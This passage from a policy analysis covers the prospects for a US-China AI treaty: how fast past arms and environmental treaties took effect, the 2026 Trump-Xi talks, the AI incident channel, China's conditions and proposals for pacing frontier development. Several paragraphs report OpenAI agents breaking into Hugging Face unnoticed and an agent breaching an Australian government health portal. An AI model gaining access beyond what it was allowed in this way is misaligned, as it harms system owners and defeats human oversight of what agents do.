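Cost and rivalry seem to explain these votes better than China's signature alone. American chemical companies expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and the two arms treaties dealt with the Soviet Union. Limits on burning coal and oil would have raised costs for American industry but not for its Chinese competitors. Limits on frontier AI look more like Kyoto, because they would restrain a leading American industry that competes directly with a Chinese one. The Senate might be more likely to approve a narrow AI treaty that cost American companies little.

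Governments replaced Kyoto's division with the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which every country sets its own target. The United States and China had announced their plans together a year earlier, which helped bring others in. Nearly every state joined, but the targets are not binding. Finke points out that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their new plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. The United States has withdrawn twice. An AI agreement on this model would have a better chance of including China, but each government would decide how far to restrain its companies.

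### How fast treaties move

American AI developers could work at half speed for only about one to two years before Chinese ones caught up, on the estimates that favour a slowdown most. Most of these treaties would have used up much of that time before they took effect:

| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | The three original parties | 66 days after signing |
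| INF | Two parties | Just under 6 months after signing |
| Montreal | 11 states with two-thirds of CFC use | 15 months after signing |
| Washington | All five parties | 18 months after signing |
| Kyoto | 55 states, with 55% of industrial countries' emissions | 7 years after adoption |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

Only the two treaties with the fewest required parties took effect within a period as short as American developers' lead of six or seven months. Both followed years of talks, which these figures leave out. Even so, the figures support requiring few parties. If China were willing, a treaty that needed only Chinese and American ratification could take effect as quickly as the INF Treaty did. Otherwise, a treaty among the United States and a few allies could take effect just as quickly, but it would need a plan for when China caught up.

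The Montreal Protocol gives a rough idea of how long it might take to bring China into an agreement after others have signed. China joined almost four years after the others had signed, which would be far too slow for AI. But most of that time passed before anyone had offered it money, and it joined less than 12 months after the fund was created. If the United States and its allies had an offer ready on the day they began to slow down, and China responded as quickly as it did in 1991, it could join before its developers had caught up. However, no other treaty in this section brought in a missing great power so quickly, and China could easily replace the chemicals it gave up.

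## The 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. By the American account, they also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. These agreements are not binding and do not limit the models that either country may build. A treaty that needed only American and Chinese ratification could take effect within months if both governments wanted one.

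### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Little came of them, and analysts disagree about why. In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the discussion drifted towards politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames generalists on both sides.

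The two descriptions are of the same American delegation, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department. Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy, but neither ran an agency that could test a model, so the Asia Society's description seems more accurate.

In November 2024, in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their declaration did not make either country's restraint depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the diplomats negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each government already wanted to follow the policy. The Geneva channel did not continue after the administration changed in Washington two months later.

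In May 2026, Trump became the first American president to visit Beijing since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". On AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. The Asia Society noted that summer that Beijing had presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement. China was therefore more willing than the United States to record the talks formally, at least at first.

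### The September agreement

Chinese and American economic teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* that the teams set up an AI dialogue within their existing trade consultations, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, and held its first session straight away.

Xi's state visit ended on 25 September, and the two governments then announced almost identical results. According to *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the countries would exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits", hold the next round in November and establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The American version, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), has the same three elements.

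The American and Chinese accounts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The Trump administration now officially calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to the new term. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese texts kept "AI", and the foreign ministry avoided contradicting Trump, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

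The new name could make a treaty ambiguous. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for the kind of system that MIRI's draft would forbid, but the administration also applies it to chatbots that people use every day. If negotiators agreed to restrict "SI" without defining it, one side could think it had promised to forgo a future technology while the other thought it had promised to regulate an existing industry.

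Washington also set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported talking to China but wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He said the United States would reject any "globalist scheme of control".

### What the incident channel would need

Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Neither government has said what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what each country would have to tell the other.

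Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, and thinks anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

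The choice of threshold matters because minor incidents are often the most useful warnings. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did little known damage, so a similar break-in at a Chinese company might fall below Chan's threshold but would meet Triolo's. Such a case is plausible, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent also breached a government health data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

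Triolo says both governments would first need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents, and then technical staff to handle the reports. The binding American rules are state laws, such as California's, while China's framework for rapid reporting is only guidance. Companies also cannot report incidents they have not noticed, and OpenAI had not noticed the attack on Hugging Face. In a similar case between the two countries, the victim might well find the attack first, and the channel would then be used mainly to explain it. An explanation would be valuable if it stopped a government from retaliating, but it would do little to prevent the accident.

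### The understanding in Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he hoped the dialogue would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, but added that "we should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

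Trump and Xi met nine days later in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) and other outlets.

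VOA pointed out that this agreement appears in no written statement from the summit. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", a line that Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes alongside Bessent's version. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (roughly, "an algorithm must not decide about life and death") says the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no particular limits on military systems.

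Even Bessent's version leaves a lot unsettled. A human might count as "involved" by approving a whole operation in advance or by confirming every strike. Nobody has said which actions are "major", or how each country would verify the other's compliance. The Pentagon had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September to expand its use of AI and drones. The understanding covers far more than the 2024 declaration on nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi both publicly affirmed, but there is less evidence that both governments accept it.

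Beijing is willing to make general written statements on military AI. In late November the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad, which cited the South China Morning Post. As reported, the statement contains no specific limits, but it suggests that China prefers to make such commitments where many countries are involved.

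Trump described the Shenzhen results more broadly than Bessent did. He said the two leaders would implement "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). But he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and during the same trip he declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These remarks are more consistent with similar national rules in the two countries than with a treaty that could overrule either government.

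### The November round

The dialogue between Bessent and He was separate from the presidents' meeting, and its second session was due by the end of November. In early October, the Chinese account Yuyuan Tantian set out three aims for that session in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). According to the post, people close to the Chinese negotiators said the concrete issues had been left for that session because of a lack of time. World Journal's *中美11月將針對AI對話 央視旗下媒體提出3方向*, which reports on the post, identifies the account as belonging to state television and notes that Washington had published no agenda of its own.

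The first aim was to agree on categories of AI risk, including what counts as a major risk and when a model is seriously out of control. The second was to settle which incidents countries would have to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would happen if a country failed to report one. The third was to place AI governance in a wider framework and give more countries a say.

The second aim comes closest to a binding obligation because it includes consequences for breaking the rule. It also would not limit anyone's AI development, so it might be an easier first treaty than one that slowed research. The account quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, suggesting that California could build trust with China before the federal government acted. California has already passed a law on reporting AI incidents, but American states cannot make treaties, so it could set an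 example more easily than make a commitment.

Taiwan's United Daily News reported on 21 November that the two governments had confirmed the session for 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the next topic be what developers must do before they release a system. By 5 December neither government was known to have published a result, and it was unclear whether the session had taken place.

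Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, He Lifeng's counterpart in the AI talks, runs a department behind two of the measures that Beijing complains about most. The Treasury helped to draft the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. It has also imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's Commerce Ministry says the allegations have no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*.

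China has responded cautiously so far. On 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. A Commerce Ministry researcher, Zhou Mi, said China was "having some patience" but still had many options. China's language has since become harsher. On 4 December Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain" of export controls, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

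### What Beijing wants and refuses

China's foreign ministry rejected the American companies' call to slow down. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for open and inclusive development instead.

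According to Global Times, the question to Guo also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatened American national security. Guo may therefore have been responding to that claim as much as to pacing. Alberto attributed the harsher phrase "Cold War playbook" to Beijing, but it does not appear in either outlet's account of what Guo said, so it may have come from state media commentary. Either way, Falcucci's worry that Amodei's language would put China off seems to have been justified.

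Chinese state television had set out conditions for talks about two weeks earlier, in a post that analysts widely read as an official signal. According to the Center for American Progress, the post's first principle was to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was that American rules must apply equally to American companies. The broadcaster asked why Washington should want China to restrict its models before the US government had investigated companies such as Anthropic and subjected them to outside audits.

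The Center thinks Washington has already largely met the second condition, since American developers face state investigations, audit rules and federal limits on releases. This is a fair answer to the charge that American companies go unregulated, but it is less convincing on transparency, because the federal framework is secret and Beijing cannot check what it requires. A condition that the rules be public, which the Center and members of Congress have also demanded, would be harder to meet.

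The first condition would be much harder to apply. Washington justifies its chip controls on security grounds, while Beijing sees them as economic competition. A model that can find flaws in software is a commercial product, a defensive tool and a weapon. Zilan Qian, whom the Center cites, notes that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many different ways. The Center would therefore start with a narrow definition and widen it later. It also cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could cause serious harm. Of the Chinese statements described here, this proposal comes closest to offering shared limits, but it gives no details.

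Xi has also spoken about control. When he opened the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative with 29 founding countries, he first praised openness, which most listeners took to mean open-weight models, and then said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Center describes the organisation as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, so it is partly a tool of rivalry. Some experts nevertheless took the speech as a hint that Beijing might restrict open-weight models if they became a security problem. In October, China proposed export controls on AI tools capable of hacking, which fits that interpretation, at least for hacking ability.

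Beijing prefers the United Nations as the forum for governing AI. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo replied that the UN should be "the main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also called the American talks an important pathway. This position is hard to reconcile with that of Kratsios, who objects to the kind of global governance Guo recommended. A treaty between the two countries alone, such as the core of the MIRI draft, would avoid the dispute about the UN, but other governments might see it as the kind of superpower conspiracy that China once saw in the nuclear treaties.

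Beijing has not publicly offered to slow its developers, and its stated conditions would fit some agreements better than others. A training limit that applied to everyone would at least treat American and Chinese companies alike. Amodei's plan would raise Beijing's main objection from the start, because the United States would keep its chip controls during the negotiations.

### Bessent's reason not to pause

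On 8 September Bessent argued that nothing can start without China. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to the Center. Guo's remarks six days later seemed to support his argument.

Bessent's argument leaves open what the United States would do if China were willing. The Center thinks a Chinese offer might or might not change the American position. Under this administration, the position looks more likely to stay the same. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and after Shenzhen he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". The United States has also asked the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, not to govern AI. These reasons would still apply if China agreed to stop. Chinese consent therefore looks necessary but not sufficient for this administration to accept a slowdown.

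Bessent gave another reason in November. He said that any AI-based attack "that you see" comes from Chinese models, and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The first claim is wrong, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The second could justify never slowing down, because there will always be some dangerous model for a better one to defend against. Staying at the frontier also does little against loss of control, where the frontier model is itself the danger.

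Bessent is more open to cooperation on narrower risks. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he has mentioned possible protocols to address uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Before the September session, Reuters reported an American proposal that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks.

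Keeping dangerous models away from non-state actors would eventually mean dealing with open-weight models. Washington has weakened its own case on this by encouraging American open models and exempting Chinese ones from its testing framework. It could hardly ask Beijing to ban open models while allowing them at home.

Some members of Congress would go much further than Bessent. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence before 2027. Her post, as VOA quoted it, did not make either step depend on China.

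### What the talks could become

The Center for American Progress wanted the September session to begin discussing how to pace frontier development. It proposed opening with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had argued that showing China what American researchers were seeing, and how they were responding, would be "a huge way to influence" it. Officials would then ask outright whether China was open to pacing. The Center listed five results to aim for, and by early December the governments had achieved roughly one and a half of them:

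| Proposed result | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Agreed in September, without published details |
| A definition of threats serious enough to justify slowing down | None published, though state television's account listed a definition of major risk as an aim for November |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A general dialogue with a date, but no public mention of pacing |
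| A joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | None |
| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control | None |

The proposal on research is the easiest to carry out. The Center argues that better methods of controlling AI give no country a lasting advantage, and that American laboratories should consider publishing such methods even if Chinese ones do not. Chinese developers could then use them in open-weight models that Americans download. The argument is good for most safety research but weaker for methods that also make models more useful, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably is worth money to a competitor.

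MacCarthy and Schonander argue for less ambitious talks. They want specialists from the two governments to exchange ways of testing models and reducing risks, without bargaining or seeking a treaty or even shared norms. The first topics would be cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The talks would exclude export controls and any American pressure on China to restrict open models. The two sides might discuss release restrictions later, once they had rebuilt some trust.

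They would also leave out Chinese access to American models. Anthropic shared its Mythos model with organisations that needed to repair their software. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington.

Their approach has a good chance of producing some results because it asks neither government to give anything up. It works for measures that each country would want whatever the other did, such as better tests for biological weapons risks. It cannot deliver a slowdown, because slowing is much less attractive to a country whose rival keeps going. Bessent's objection is that the United States would be slowing alone, and an exchange in which neither side's actions depend on the other's would not answer it. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration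 official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, disagreed with them for a similar reason and wanted the talks to seek agreements that placed some constraints on both countries.

The Asia Society is more worried about who would carry out any agreement. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the officials who understand frontier models cannot make decisions about them, and those with the power to decide cannot evaluate the models. In the United States, CAISI tests models but cannot block their release. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations, although its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July.

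China has a similar gap. Its ministries for industry, science, security and the internet all have some claim to oversee AI, as does the army, but none has clear authority to judge the risks of a frontier model. If inspectors from one country found something alarming, it is not obvious which office in the other country would have both the knowledge to understand the finding and the power to act on it.

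The September arrangement closed half of this gap. Bessent and He are close enough to their presidents to ensure that promises are kept, but their departments are not equipped to evaluate AI models, and Bessent's staff is small. One possible source of expertise is the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency, which has tested Anthropic's models in secret for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024. The Asia Society thinks nuclear and biological risks might be the easiest early topic, since neither country wants third parties to gain dangerous knowledge in these fields. Cyberattacks are a more sensitive subject because each government accuses the other of carrying them out.

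A lack of capacity does not explain everything. Washington and Beijing agreed on the incident channel within days once their leaders wanted a result, and governments can hire experts. But the two governments went months without defining an incident, as one would expect if nobody on either side had the job of writing the definition.

Another weakness is that the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted AI risks kept apart from commercial disputes, and the governments did the opposite. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia, which cites the Financial Times. If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue could end too. The arrangement would help if Washington wanted to offer China chips in exchange for limits on AI, since the same two officials could negotiate both, but MacCarthy and Schonander oppose such a bargain and nobody in the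 administration has proposed one.

The Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one to two years to produce technical channels and limited confidence-building measures, which would cover loss of control only in the most optimistic case. On the most favourable estimates, an American slowdown to half speed could last about as long. A slowdown that began now would therefore probably end before the talks produced limits on Chinese AI development.

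Other experts expect even less. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" any time soon. McGuire thinks the modest September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Chan also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk. McGuire's and Chan's explanations partly support Amodei's view that a larger lead would make negotiation easier, but in 2026 Trump's confidence led only to talks.

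Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Britain takes over the G20 presidency there, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to have an AI safety "pact" ready for the next summit, in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek article based on Politico's reporting, says he would need both US and Chinese approval. One senior figure familiar with the discussions described the approach as "almost" a coalition of the willing, a phrase that usually means going ahead with whoever agrees. Burnham's government has not said which countries the pact could proceed without.
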